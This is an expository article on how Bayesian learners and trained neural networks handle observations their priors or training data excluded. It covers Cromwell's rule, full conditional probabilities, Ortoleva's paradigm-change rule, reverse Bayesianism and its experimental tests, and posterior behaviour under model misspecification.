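# How learning systems respond to observations their priors or training data excluded

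## What it means for a learner to have excluded something

A learning system changes its predictions as data arrive. Some learners are idealised. A statistician lists the possible explanations, assigns each a prior probability, and revises those probabilities using Bayes' theorem. Others are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of examples until the predictions improve. Both the prior and the training data leave things out. A doctor's list of diagnoses may lack the patient's disease. A language model (a network trained to predict text) whose training data end in January contains no news from the following June.

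How a learner should respond to an observation it had excluded, and how it does respond, depend a good deal on how the learner excluded it. Everyday phrases such as "it never considered that" cover several situations that differ mathematically.

### Bayes' rule with a bag of balls

Suppose that somebody fills a bag with coloured balls, and a learner draws one ball at a time, notes its colour and puts it back. The learner has three hypotheses. Under A, the bag holds three red balls for every white one. Under B, it holds three white balls for every red one. Under C, every ball is red. Before the first draw the learner gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and gives C zero. These numbers are the prior. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data: for a red ball, 3/4 under A, 1/4 under B and 1 under C. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis once the data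 are in, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. For a red ball, P(E) is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2, so one red draw raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 3/4. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative terms, as the statistician Dennis Lindley remarks in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), so the posterior from one draw is the prior for the next.

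The same rule is easier to use in odds form, where P(E) cancels:

posterior odds of H against K = prior odds of H against K × P(E | H) / P(E | K)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. One red ball multiplies the odds of A against B by three, and two multiply them by nine. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of*, Laplace arrived at the rule independently, from the intuition that the new odds should be the old odds times this ratio.

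The support of a distribution is the set of things to which it gives positive probability or, for continuous quantities, positive density. The support of this learner's prior is A and B. Similarly, the support of a training distribution is the set of inputs it could produce.

### Three kinds of exclusion

Hypothesis C is excluded, meaning that its prior is exactly zero. Suppose the learner draws a hundred red balls in a row. Each draw favours C over A by four to three, and together they favour it by about three trillion to one. The posterior of C is still zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. The learner ends up almost certain of A. The result would have been the same if C had been missing from the list altogether. Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some, so a learner can become confident in a wrong one.

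A blue ball raises a different problem. The learner can represent blue as an outcome, but neither A nor B allows for it, so P(blue) is zero and a blue ball is a zero-probability event. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0, which leaves the posterior of A undefined, not zero. The rule comes from the identity P(H and E) = P(H | E) × P(E), which here becomes 0 = P(H | E) × 0, and any value of P(H | E) satisfies that. Adding a fourth hypothesis that includes blue balls but has a prior of zero would not help, because its numerator would also be zero.

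Events with prior probability zero can be ordinary. In *Bayesian defeat of certainties* (2024), Michael Rescorla gives the example of an astronomer who learns an asteroid's velocity. If velocity can take any value on a continuous scale, all but countably many exact values have probability zero, even though the asteroid has some exact velocity. Choosing a different prior does not avoid the problem. Alan Hájek proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that any real-valued probability measure on an uncountable set of possibilities fails to give positive probability to uncountably many of its subsets. Statisticians routinely use densities to condition on such measurements. There are also general rules for conditioning on zero-probability events, but they need information that the prior probabilities alone do not contain.

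If a learner's list of possible draws from a bag is red, white and blue, and it pulls out a brass key, it was unaware of that possibility and had assigned it no probability, not even zero. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, illustrates unawareness with someone wondering what the local cinema will show tonight. She considers French and German films, thrillers and comedies, and has a probability for each combination. Then it occurs to her that the film could be a drama. Bayes' rule handles learning that a proposition already on her list is true, but here she has discovered that the list was incomplete, so she has nothing yet to condition on. The paper explicitly sets aside the separate question of what to do on learning something to which one had given probability zero.

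Hájek makes a related distinction between probability zero and a "probability gap", a proposition with no probability value. A gap can arise because a person is unaware of a proposition, or because they understand it but decline to assign it a probability.

### Zero and nearly zero

A learner that updates by Bayes' rule can recover from a very small prior probability, given enough evidence, but not from a prior of zero. Suppose a hypothesis has prior odds of one to a billion, and each observation favours it by ten to one. Nine such observations multiply the odds by a billion and bring them to even, provided the observations are independent given each hypothesis. Nine newspapers that copy one wire report count as one observation.

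| Observations | Odds from a near-zero prior | Probability | Probability from a zero prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 6 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 0 |

On a logarithmic scale, the effects of observations add instead of multiplying. Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* uses the example of a prior of −30 bits, which is about one in a billion because each bit is a factor of two. An observation that favors the hypothesis by ten to one adds a little over three bits. A probability of zero is at minus infinity on this scale, so no finite amount of evidence can raise it. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* shows this in odds, where multiplying 0 : 1 by any finite likelihood ratio gives 0 : 1 again.

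The table also shows why the two are hard to tell apart from outside. After six strong observations, the near-zero learner has raised its probability for the hypothesis by a factor of a million, but only to one in a thousand. An observer who stopped there would probably conclude that the learner had ignored the evidence.

Irina Basieva, Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues tested whether people follow Bayes' rule after ruling something out in *Quantum probability updating from zero priors (by-passing Cromwell's rule)* (2017). Participants read a story about a jewel theft that initially put the victim's husband and son beyond suspicion. They rated how likely each character was to be the thief, then received a further clue. In 20% of cases, participants raised a suspect's probability from close to zero to very high in a single step. Basieva and colleagues count this as a violation of Bayes' rule.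 But the rule allows such a jump if the starting probability is above zero and the clue is strong enough, so whether these cases violate it depends on how much weight the clue deserved.

### Cromwell's rule

The usual advice is not to assign probabilities of zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), Lindley proposed adding this requirement to the axioms of probability. If a quantity can take only finitely many values, each should have a nonzero probability, and if it is continuous, its density should be nonzero everywhere. He called the requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule is commonly stated as giving no empirical claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Logical and mathematical claims are exempt because they can be settled by reasoning alone, as a long, accurate calculation can settle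 the millionth digit of π.

Lindley's main example is a scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from a fair coin. After seeing a hundred zeros, the scientist still gives a one in the next place a probability of 1/2, because every other value for the coin's bias had a prior of zero. Spreading a prior density over all possible biases fixes this by letting the forecast follow the observed frequency. But if the sequence alternates (0, 1, 0, 1), the scientist still forecasts about 1/2, because the new model leaves out any dependence between one place and the next. A model with that dependence fails in turn on a longer pattern, because each model in the series assigns zero prior probability to possibilities that the next one allows.

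A learner can give every hypothesis on its list a nonzero prior, as Cromwell's rule requires, and still exclude many others by leaving them off the list. Lindley accepted this as part of practical work. He recommended using a simplified model as long as its probability is near one, and being ready to drop it when the data look wrong.

Ordinary updating also breaks the rule against zero probabilities, because a Bayesian who learns E gives E probability 1 and its negation probability 0. Hájek notes that the rule therefore conflicts with the equally popular demand to update by conditioning. In Rescorla's example, a scientist conditions on an experimental result that her assistant has misreported, and afterwards no evidence with positive probability can overturn the false result. So a learner can acquire exclusions that were not in its prior by treating a fallible report as certain.

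### What a trained network excludes

A neural network has no written list of hypotheses. What it has is a set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together turn an input x into a probability for each possible output y. Write this forecast as q(y | x), and write p for the distribution that produces the training examples. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log q(y | x) over examples drawn from p. Samuel Müller, Noah Hollmann and Frank Hutter, in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024), set out what this amounts to. First split the average into an average over inputs and, for each input, an average over outputs:

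loss = E over x from p(x) of { E over y from p(y | x) of [ −log q(y | x) ] }

Then add and subtract log p(y | x) inside the square brackets. The loss becomes the sum of two parts:

loss = E over x from p(x) of { KL( p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) ) } + a term without q in it

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with q when p generates the data. It is zero only when the two agree. The remaining term measures the randomness in the data, which no choice of weights changes. Minimising cross-entropy therefore means making the network's forecast as close as possible to the true conditional distribution, on average over the training inputs. With unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation, the match would be exact wherever p(x) is positive.

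The condition on p(x) is the important part. If there are finitely many inputs, the first part of the loss is a sum of each input's KL divergence multiplied by p(x). An error on an input that makes up half the training distribution adds half its size to the sum, while an error on an input that turns up once in a billion examples adds a billionth. Where p(x) = 0, the input adds nothing, whatever the network outputs. There is also no right answer there, since p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x) is 0/0, as in the blue ball example.

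Bayes' rule is undefined when an observation has probability zero, but the network produces a forecast for any input of the right format. Because the same weights serve all inputs, training on some of them affects the forecasts for the rest. How it affects them depends on the architecture and the course of training, not just the loss. Müller and colleagues add that for a network there is no apparent difference between an input of probability zero and one of probability very close to zero, because neither is typically in the training data.

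Neural networks mostly exclude outputs by giving them probabilities near zero, rather than exactly zero. Networks that choose among a fixed set of outputs normally end in a softmax, which takes the exponential of each output's score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so each output keeps some probability, barring numerical rounding or a deliberate mask. The cross-entropy loss also discourages zeros, because −log 0 is infinite and the network would incur that loss if it gave probability zero to something that then occurred in training. In that limited sense, cross-entropy enforces Cromwell's rule. An output missing from the set is a different case, closer to unawareness. A classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" divides all its probability between them when shown a horse.

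A network may give an outcome a positive probability and still be unable to learn from observing it. In the bag example, if A and B each give blue a one per cent chance, a blue ball no longer makes the update undefined. But because both hypotheses give it the same likelihood, their probabilities don't change, and after fifty blue balls in a row the forecast for the next draw is still one per cent blue. To learn to expect blue, the learner needs a hypothesis under which blue is common, with a prior above zero. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network has anything that plays this role.

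### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

A trained network can take in new information through updates to its weights or through in-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged. In in-context learning, the user puts examples or facts into the prompt, and the network computes a forecast from the whole prompt in what Müller and colleagues describe as a single forward pass. They interpret the result as an approximation to a posterior predictive distribution, which is the forecast of the next observation averaged over hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability. The hypotheses here are the tasks that generated the pretraining sequences, and the distribution of those tasks, the task prior, serves as the Bayesian prior. If this interpretation is right, a task outside the support of the task prior is an excluded hypothesis, and examples in the prompt cannot raise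 its probability above zero. The interpretation is only approximate, though, and the derivation provides no guarantees for prompts that the pretraining distribution could not have produced.

Further training changes a network's weights by following a gradient, not by multiplying a prior by a likelihood as Bayesian updating does. For a softmax output under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of the answer that occurred is q − 1, where q is the probability the network had given that answer. The lower that probability was, the harder a training step pushes the score up, with nearly full strength at one in a billion and hardly any at 99%. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, a small prior slows every later step towards belief. The drawback of the training step is that it also changes weights on which other predictions depend.

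The two routes also differ in how long the change lasts. A prompt reporting fifty blue balls affects only the forecasts made while it is in context, and the next conversation starts from the same unchanged weights. Training on the same fifty draws changes the network for every later user.

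## Rules for learning what had probability zero or was never imagined

Bayes' rule is undefined when a learner draws a blue ball after giving that event probability zero. The rules that philosophers, mathematicians and economists have proposed for such events all require the learner to have something in addition to its prior. The brass key requires different rules because the learner had never thought of it.

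### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Elementary textbooks define P(H | E) as P(H and E) / P(E). In the 1950s, the philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi each took the conditional probability P(H | E) as basic instead and gave axioms for it directly. P(H) is then shorthand for the probability of H given no information. A learner that follows such axioms can assign probability zero to drawing a blue ball and still specify what probabilities it would assign after drawing one.

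Earman (2020), in *Believing the Unbelievable*, sets out a version called a full conditional probability, in which every event except the logically impossible one can serve as the condition. It has three axioms:

1. For any condition G, P(· | G) is a probability distribution.
2. P(G | G) = 1.
3. If E is part of F, and F is part of G, then P(E | G) = P(E | F) × P(F | G).

If P(F | G) is positive, dividing by it gives the textbook formula, so the learner agrees with Bayes' rule wherever the rule is defined. Where it is undefined, as with the blue ball, the prior still doesn't determine the value.

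The axioms do link zero-probability events to each other. Suppose drawing a blue ball and drawing a green ball both had probability zero, but the learner gives blue a probability of 2/3 if the ball is blue or green. If the ball is blue, the learner gives a probability of 0.9 that a prankster has tampered with the bag. The third axiom then fixes the probability of "blue, and a prankster", given blue or green, at 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6.

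Full conditional probabilities are a type of Popper function, and other Popper functions may allow fewer conditions. Rényi's conditional probabilities also use a chosen set of conditions, so they can describe, for example, a number picked evenly from the whole real line, which no ordinary probability distribution can do. If the number is known to lie in a finite interval, the chance that it lies in a shorter interval within it is the shorter length divided by the longer.

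### A ranked list of fallback priors

A lexicographic prior is a ranked list of ordinary priors. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel developed the idea for decision theory in 1991. After an observation, the learner takes the highest-ranked prior that gave the observation positive probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. For example, a learner drawing balls from a bag might have a top prior under which the bag holds only red and white balls, and a second under which a quarter of the balls are blue. The learner updates the top prior if it draws a red ball, but uses the second if it draws a blue one.

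With finitely many outcomes, one can write any full conditional probability as a list like this. The list makes it easier to see a limit of these repairs: a lexicographic learner can handle a zero-probability event and still fail to consider an excluded hypothesis that the evidence favours. Suppose the second prior says that every ball is red. A hundred red balls in a row favour it enormously over the first prior, but the learner still doesn't use it, because the first prior gave that run a positive (if tiny) probability.

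### Exact measurements and the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

For measurements on a continuous scale, probability theorists mostly use an approach Andrei Kolmogorov introduced in 1933. The learner chooses in advance a question, such as "what is the asteroid's velocity?", and a posterior for every possible answer. These posteriors form a regular conditional distribution if each is a probability distribution that depends only on the answer, and together they average back to the prior.

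Suppose a machine picks a number x uniformly between 0 and 1 and makes a coin that lands heads with probability x. The obvious rule is P(heads | x) = x. This rule meets the averaging condition for x below 1/2 because the area under it from 0 to 1/2 is 1/8, which is also the prior probability that x is below 1/2 and the coin lands heads. The condition also holds for every other range of x.

Changing the rule at the single point x = 0.3, so that it gives heads a probability of 0.9 there, changes no area, so the altered rule passes too. The prior therefore doesn't determine the posterior for any single answer, although it does determine the posteriors for almost all answers taken together. In practice people use the smooth version. A learner with such a rule can also lose a certainty, which the textbook formula never allows. Before learning that x is 0.3, it gave probability 1 to x not being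 exactly 0.3, and afterwards it gives that probability 0.

The choice of question affects the answer, as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox shows. Suppose a meteorite lands at a random point on a perfectly spherical Earth, with regions of equal area equally likely to be hit. A learner hears that it landed exactly on the circle formed by the Greenwich and 180th meridians. How likely is it that the meteorite landed within 30 degrees of the equator?

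The answer is 1/2 if the learner asked "what is the longitude?" and 1/3 if the learner asked "how far from this circle did it land?" Both calculations are correct. They differ because each question approximates the circle with a thin region of a different shape. A small range of longitudes gives a slice that is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so more of its area lies near the equator. A small range of distances from the circle gives a band of equal width all the way round. As both regions shrink to the same circle, the probabilities along them stay different.

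Kolmogorov concluded that it makes no sense to condition on an isolated event of probability zero, such as a random point on a sphere landing on a particular circle. With a real instrument the difficulty usually disappears, because a longitude reading with a small error places the point in a thin slice that has positive probability. But the learner has to know how the observation was made, and knowing only that the point landed on the circle isn't enough.

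### Ortoleva's rule for changing paradigm

Regular conditional distributions suit a learner that expected one of infinitely many possible answers and got one of them. Drawing a blue ball instead suggests that the learner was wrong about the bag. The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule for that situation in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012). His learner has several priors, a weight for each (a prior over priors), and a threshold between 0 and 1.

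1. Before any news, the learner adopts the prior with the greatest weight.
2. When it observes an event, it checks what probability the adopted prior gave to that event. If this is above the threshold, it updates the adopted prior by Bayes' rule and stops.
3. Otherwise it goes back to the original weights and multiplies each by the probability that the prior in question gave to the event.
4. It adopts the prior with the largest product and updates that prior on the event.

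Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the learner has three priors about the bag. Under the first, nobody has tampered with the bag, so it holds red and white balls in one of the two proportions from the last section, each with probability 1/2. Under the second, somebody has mixed in blue balls, which make up either a tenth or half of the total, with equal probability. Under the third, somebody has swapped the bag for one in which 90% of the balls are blue. A red first draw has probability 1/2 under the first prior, so the learner applies Bayes' rule, but a blue one has probability zero, so the learner goes back to the weights on the three priors.

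| Prior | Weight | Probability of blue | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has tampered | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Some blue balls mixed in | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Bag swapped | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The learner adopts the second prior. The third makes a blue ball three times as likely, but it started with a quarter of the second's weight. Updating the second prior on the blue ball raises the probability that half the balls are blue from 1/2 to 5/6, and the learner now gives the next draw a 43% chance of being blue. If the learner had first learned of two blue balls at once, the product of weight and likelihood would have been about 0.010 for the second prior and 0.016 for the third, and it would have adopted the third.

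An ordinary Bayesian who averaged over the same three priors would have given blue a probability of 4.2% from the start, not zero, and after seeing one blue ball would put the chance that the next is blue at 63%. Ortoleva's learner gets a different answer because it commits to one prior at a time. Both learners need at least one prior that gives the event a positive probability.

With a threshold of zero, the rule agrees with Bayes' rule on every event the adopted prior gave positive probability. With a higher threshold, it can depart from Bayes' rule after events that were merely improbable. Ortoleva intended this, since he also wanted to describe how people overreact to unexpected news. But the learner does not always change priors after going back to the weights. Ten white balls in a row had a probability of about 0.03 under the first prior, which is below the threshold. If the other two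 priors split their remaining balls evenly between red and white, they give those draws a far lower probability, and the learner readopts the first.

### Earman's objection

Earman argues that the standard repairs work only temporarily, because conditioning itself creates zero probabilities. Even a prior that follows Cromwell's rule will break it after one update.

Some philosophers recommend infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. A learner can use them to give every point on a continuous scale a nonzero probability, which is impossible with real numbers. But when the learner becomes certain of an event F, it still gives everything incompatible with F a probability of exactly zero, so the problem of learning from zero-probability events soon returns.

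Full conditional probabilities can fail to determine a learner's second update. Suppose the learner has learned F and now believes whatever its function gives conditional on F. If it then learns G, it should use the probabilities conditional on both F and G. When F and G are incompatible, the function gives no such probabilities, because F and G can't both be true. The learner then needs a new full conditional probability, and many different ones fit its current beliefs.

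Earman next considers learning that stops short of certainty. Richard Jeffrey's rule covers a learner whose experience changes its probabilities for a set of alternatives E1, E2 and so on without settling which is true:

new P(H) = the sum, over the alternatives, of P(H | Ei) × new P(Ei)

Suppose the learner glimpses a ball by candlelight and goes from 50% to 80% confident that it is red. In the original bag example, P(A | red) is 3/4 and P(A | white) is 1/4, so Jeffrey's rule gives A a new probability of 3/4 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.65. The rule creates no new zeros as long as no alternative reaches 0 or 1, but it cannot raise an alternative Ei from zero, because P(H | Ei) would be undefined. To avoid zeros entirely, the learner would have to start without any and never become certain of anything. Earman says that an argument is needed for the claim that all learning from experience is uncertain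 in this way. Combining Jeffrey's rule with a full conditional probability lets the learner handle one zero-probability event, after which it again has to choose a new function.

He concludes that "choose some full conditional probability" is empty advice, because it amounts to telling a learner to pick a way of revising its beliefs without saying which one.

The objection that the relief is temporary has a good reply. A full conditional probability fails at the second step only if G contradicts F, which means the learner had accepted something false as certain. It then makes more sense to withdraw F than to keep conditioning on it. A learner that has kept its original function and a record of its evidence can remove F from the record and look up the probabilities given G alone in the original function. But it also needs a way to decide which of two conflicting reports to withdraw, and the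 axioms do not supply one.

The charge that the choice is arbitrary is harder to answer. A defender can reply that Bayesians often leave the initial prior to the individual too. Earman considers this option but objects that if everyone may revise as they like, shared evidence is unlikely to bring their opinions together. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases. Two learners who adopt different fallback priors after seeing a blue ball will still converge on the proportion of blue balls, provided both priors give positive density to every proportion and both learners treat the draws as independent given that proportion. Earman's objection still applies when the fallback priors have different supports.

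Sometimes the learner does not need to choose its new probabilities. Earman gives examples from quantum mechanics in which becoming certain of a suitable measurement result fixes all the learner's other probabilities, whatever they were before. He regards these cases as special.

### Adding an outcome to the list

None of these rules helps a learner that pulls out a brass key, because each needs some entry for the event before it happens. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this kind of unawareness in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian updating, the learner removes outcomes from its list and scales up the ones that remain. Here it adds an outcome and scales down the ones it already had. In both cases the surviving outcomes keep their relative probabilities. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, state the rule as

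old P(s) / old P(t) = new P(s) / new P(t)

for any two outcomes s and t that were on the old list.

Suppose a learner expects red with probability 50%, white with 30% and blue with 20%, and then discovers that a draw can also produce a key. The ratio of 5 : 3 : 2 has to stay the same, and any of these revisions keeps it:

| Probability of a key | Red | White | Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% | 27% | 18% |
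| 50% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| 90% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

The rule does not determine which row is right, which is what the learner needs to know for most decisions. Karni and Vierø's 2017 version adds a residual outcome, "something other than what I can describe", and also leaves open how a discovery changes that outcome's probability. As Becker and colleagues explain, a discovery might lower it, because one fewer thing is left to discover, or raise it, because the learner has found out how incomplete its list was.

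Steele and Stefánsson argue that the old ratios need not always survive. In their example, someone sees their partner going into their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility explains the visit, so an affair should now look less likely relative to the two simply being friends, even though the person had already considered both. Reverse Bayesianism seems right when a discovery has no bearing on the old outcomes, but the learner must judge separately whether it does.

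### Extended Bayesianism

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) studies a learner that discovers a new distinction and gets evidence about it at the same time. In the paper's example, a patient knows of three diseases that could explain his symptoms, and he assigns probability 1/2 to A, 1/4 to B and 1/4 to C. The doctor then tells him that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that tests have ruled out C2. The patient cannot condition on this in the usual way, because he had no probability for C2.

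Under extended Bayesianism, the patient revises his probabilities in two steps. He first extends his old probabilities to the finer list without changing any of them, and then conditions on the evidence as usual. If he splits C evenly, C1 and C2 get 1/8 each. Removing C2 and rescaling gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as probable as B, since the evidence rules out no part of either. But A goes from twice as probable as C to four times as probable.

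The patient chose the even split himself, and the rule allows others. A's probability would have stayed close to 1/2 if he had given nearly all of C's probability to C1, and risen close to 2/3 if he had given nearly all of it to C2. So the answer is still not unique, but here the old probabilities keep it between 1/2 and 2/3.

Those limits can disappear, as they would if the doctor had said that A, B and C each come in two variants and that the tests rule out the second variant of each. The patient could then divide each disease's probability between its variants in any proportion, and so end up with almost any probabilities for the three diseases. Piermont calls this kind of evidence a paradigm shift and thinks the rule is right not to constrain the patient's response, because the evidence has no fixed relation to anything the patient had already considered.

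Extended Bayesianism preserves fewer ratios than reverse Bayesianism, because it allows the evidence to count against part of an old event. It is stricter about where a new possibility's probability can come from. The learner has to separate the new possibility from something it could already describe. A key, for example, would have to come from an old category such as "anything else", and before conditioning it could have no more probability than that category had. Like Bayes' rule, extended Bayesianism places no real constraint on a learner that had considered its evidence impossible, so it does not solve the problem of the blue ball.

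### Experiments on people

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the old ratios, using two preregistered experiments with payments designed to reward honest estimates. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn and estimated the probability of each prize. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, but participants didn't know these numbers. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn of 15 balls, each worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. They drew one ball to show the new prize and emptied the second urn into the first. Participants then estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

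It is hard to create a real surprise in a laboratory without deceiving participants. In half of the sessions, the experimenters therefore told participants that the first urn held "two and only two prizes" and calculated the first payment from that urn, before the change. In the other sessions, they warned participants that new balls might be added, and the surprise affected the first payment too.

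Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 100%, leaving none for a new prize. They included most of those who had received the warning. Afterwards, participants lowered both estimates, but the average ratio between the two did not change detectably in three of the four groups. It did change in the group that got both the warning and the 375-token prize, where 61 of 100 participants moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

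A failure to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none. In conference slides from 2023, Becker and colleagues add Bayes factors, which compare how well "no change" and "some change" predict the data. In the first experiment, the data were between about 7 and 16 times as probable under "no change". But these Bayes factors concern averages. Only 68 of 343 participants kept their ratio exactly constant, and in each group some of the others raised theirs while some lowered it.

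The second experiment had 174 participants at the University of Warwick. Each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns containing 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour seen so far and the number in colours not yet seen. When a third or fourth colour appeared, the estimated ratios among the colours already seen did not change significantly in any of nine tests, after correction for multiple testing. The evidence is weaker than in the first experiment, with some Bayes factors below 2. The software also had a button that filled in the previous estimate, and many participants left their old estimates unchanged. When a third colour appeared in the second task, 75 of 169 participants kept the ratio constant, but 46 of those had not changed either number.

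The same data suggest how people choose a probability for a new colour, which reverse Bayesianism does not specify. A consistent participant who had set aside 20% for unseen colours would divide that 20% between the new colour and any still unseen. Participants' estimates for these two added up, on average, to between 1.2 and 2.3 times the amount they had set aside, so they moved probability from familiar colours to the new one. They also set aside less for unseen colours as they drew more marbles, although about a third still expected another colour after 30 draws.

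In both experiments the old marbles or balls stayed in place, so the old ratios were still correct. Someone who carefully rescaled their beliefs would therefore give much the same answers as someone who never questioned the ratios. *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes* (Becker, 2024), the registration for a follow-up, acknowledges this problem and describes a new experiment in which the probabilities in the urns can change.

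In the final paper, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, published online in November 2025, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues again find no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contains elements of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, they find that people eventually abandon their old model and adopt a completely different one. That looks more like Ortoleva's learner returning to its list of priors than like a proportional rescaling, though the experiment did not test his rule.

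## What happens when the true hypothesis is missing

A learner is misspecified when no hypothesis in its prior's support matches the process that generates the data. Often nothing shows the learner that something is wrong, because it may still give every possible observation a positive probability. Bayes' rule then runs normally, and the learner becomes increasingly certain of something false. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a review of the statistical literature, notes that real analyses almost never meet the assumption of a correct model. More data reduces the influence of a poorly chosen prior, but it generally doesn't make up for a missing true hypothesis.

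### A fair coin outside the prior

Müller and colleagues use a learner that allows a coin only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose it starts by giving each a probability of 1/2, and the coin is in fact fair. A head multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 by 0.6/0.3, which is 2. A tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, which is about 0.57. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.693 to the log odds and a tail takes away 0.560. A fair coin produces both equally often, so the average change per toss is

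1/2 × 0.693 − 1/2 × 0.560 ≈ 0.067

After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the log odds are about 6.7, so the learner favours 0.6 by roughly 800 to 1. After 200 tosses with 100 heads, it favours 0.6 by about 630,000 to 1.

The learner's forecast for the next toss is the average of 0.3 and 0.6, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The table gives the mean of this forecast over all sequences a fair coin could produce.

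| Tosses seen | Mean forecast of heads |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.480 |
| 20 | 0.497 |
| 100 | 0.554 |
| Limit | 0.600 |

The mean forecast starts near the right answer of 0.5, almost reaches it after 20 tosses, and then moves away from it. The mean at 20 tosses is misleading because it averages over learners that are wrong in opposite directions. A learner that has seen 8 heads in 20 tosses forecasts 0.37, and one that has seen 12 forecasts 0.59. Individual forecasts are off by about 0.09 on average after 20 tosses, compared with 0.05 before the first. After 100 tosses, about 14% of learners still favour 0.3, the worse of the two hypotheses.

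### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the true process, even if none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of this result for much larger families of hypotheses.

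The reason is easiest to see with a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations. Each observation x adds log [P(x | H) / P(x | K)] to the log odds of H against K. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions settles at its expected value under the true process, which is

KL(truth ‖ K) − KL(truth ‖ H)

If H is closer to the truth than K, this is positive, and the odds of H against K grow exponentially. For the fair coin, the KL divergence is 0.087 for the 0.3 hypothesis and 0.020 for the 0.6 hypothesis, and the difference is the 0.067 per toss calculated above. The argument doesn't require H to be true. When the true hypothesis is on the list, its divergence is zero and the posterior concentrates on it, so learning the truth is a special case of the same process.

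When Berk's set contains several hypotheses, the posterior need not settle on any of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give the example of a learner that considers only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads for a coin that is actually fair. Both hypotheses are equally far from the truth, but each head multiplies the odds of 0.8 by four and each tail divides them by four. A split of 55 to 45 in 100 tosses therefore gives odds of about a million to one in favor of one hypothesis, and more than a third of such runs are at least that uneven. Later tosses can reverse the lead and make the learner just as confident in the other hypothesis. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point, without assuming a correct model.

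Even when one hypothesis is clearly closer to the truth, a misspecified learner takes longer to find it. If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, a learner that considers only 0.2 and 0.8 still has about a 10% chance of favouring 0.2 after 50 tosses. If the true probability were 0.8, Grünwald and van Ommen put the chance of favouring 0.2 at about 2 in 100,000.

### A mixture that would have worked

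The learner that allows 0.3 and 0.6 could have forecast the fair coin perfectly, since a weight of 1/3 on 0.3 and 2/3 on 0.6 gives a forecast of exactly 0.5. But Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how well it alone predicted all the data, not by how accurate the combined forecast would be, so weight keeps shifting to whichever hypothesis did better.

Müller and colleagues show the same thing with curves. Their learner's prior includes only step functions, in which y has one level up to some value of x and another level after it, plus a little noise. The data come from a function that steps up and then back down. No single step function has this shape, but the average of two can. Suppose the true function is 0.4 for the first third of the range of x, 0.8 for the middle third and 0.4 for the last. Averaging a step from 0 up to 0.8 at the one-third point with a step from 0.8 down to 0 at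 the two-thirds point gives exactly these values.

The posterior gives those two functions almost no weight, because each is off by 0.4 in both outer thirds of the range. A step from 0.4 to 0.6 is also wrong on two thirds of the data, but only by 0.2. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, as in the paper, 30 evenly spread points would favour the smaller step by a factor of about 10^52. The forecast is therefore much too flat. More data doesn't improve it, because every new point in the outer thirds counts against both functions the learner would need to combine.

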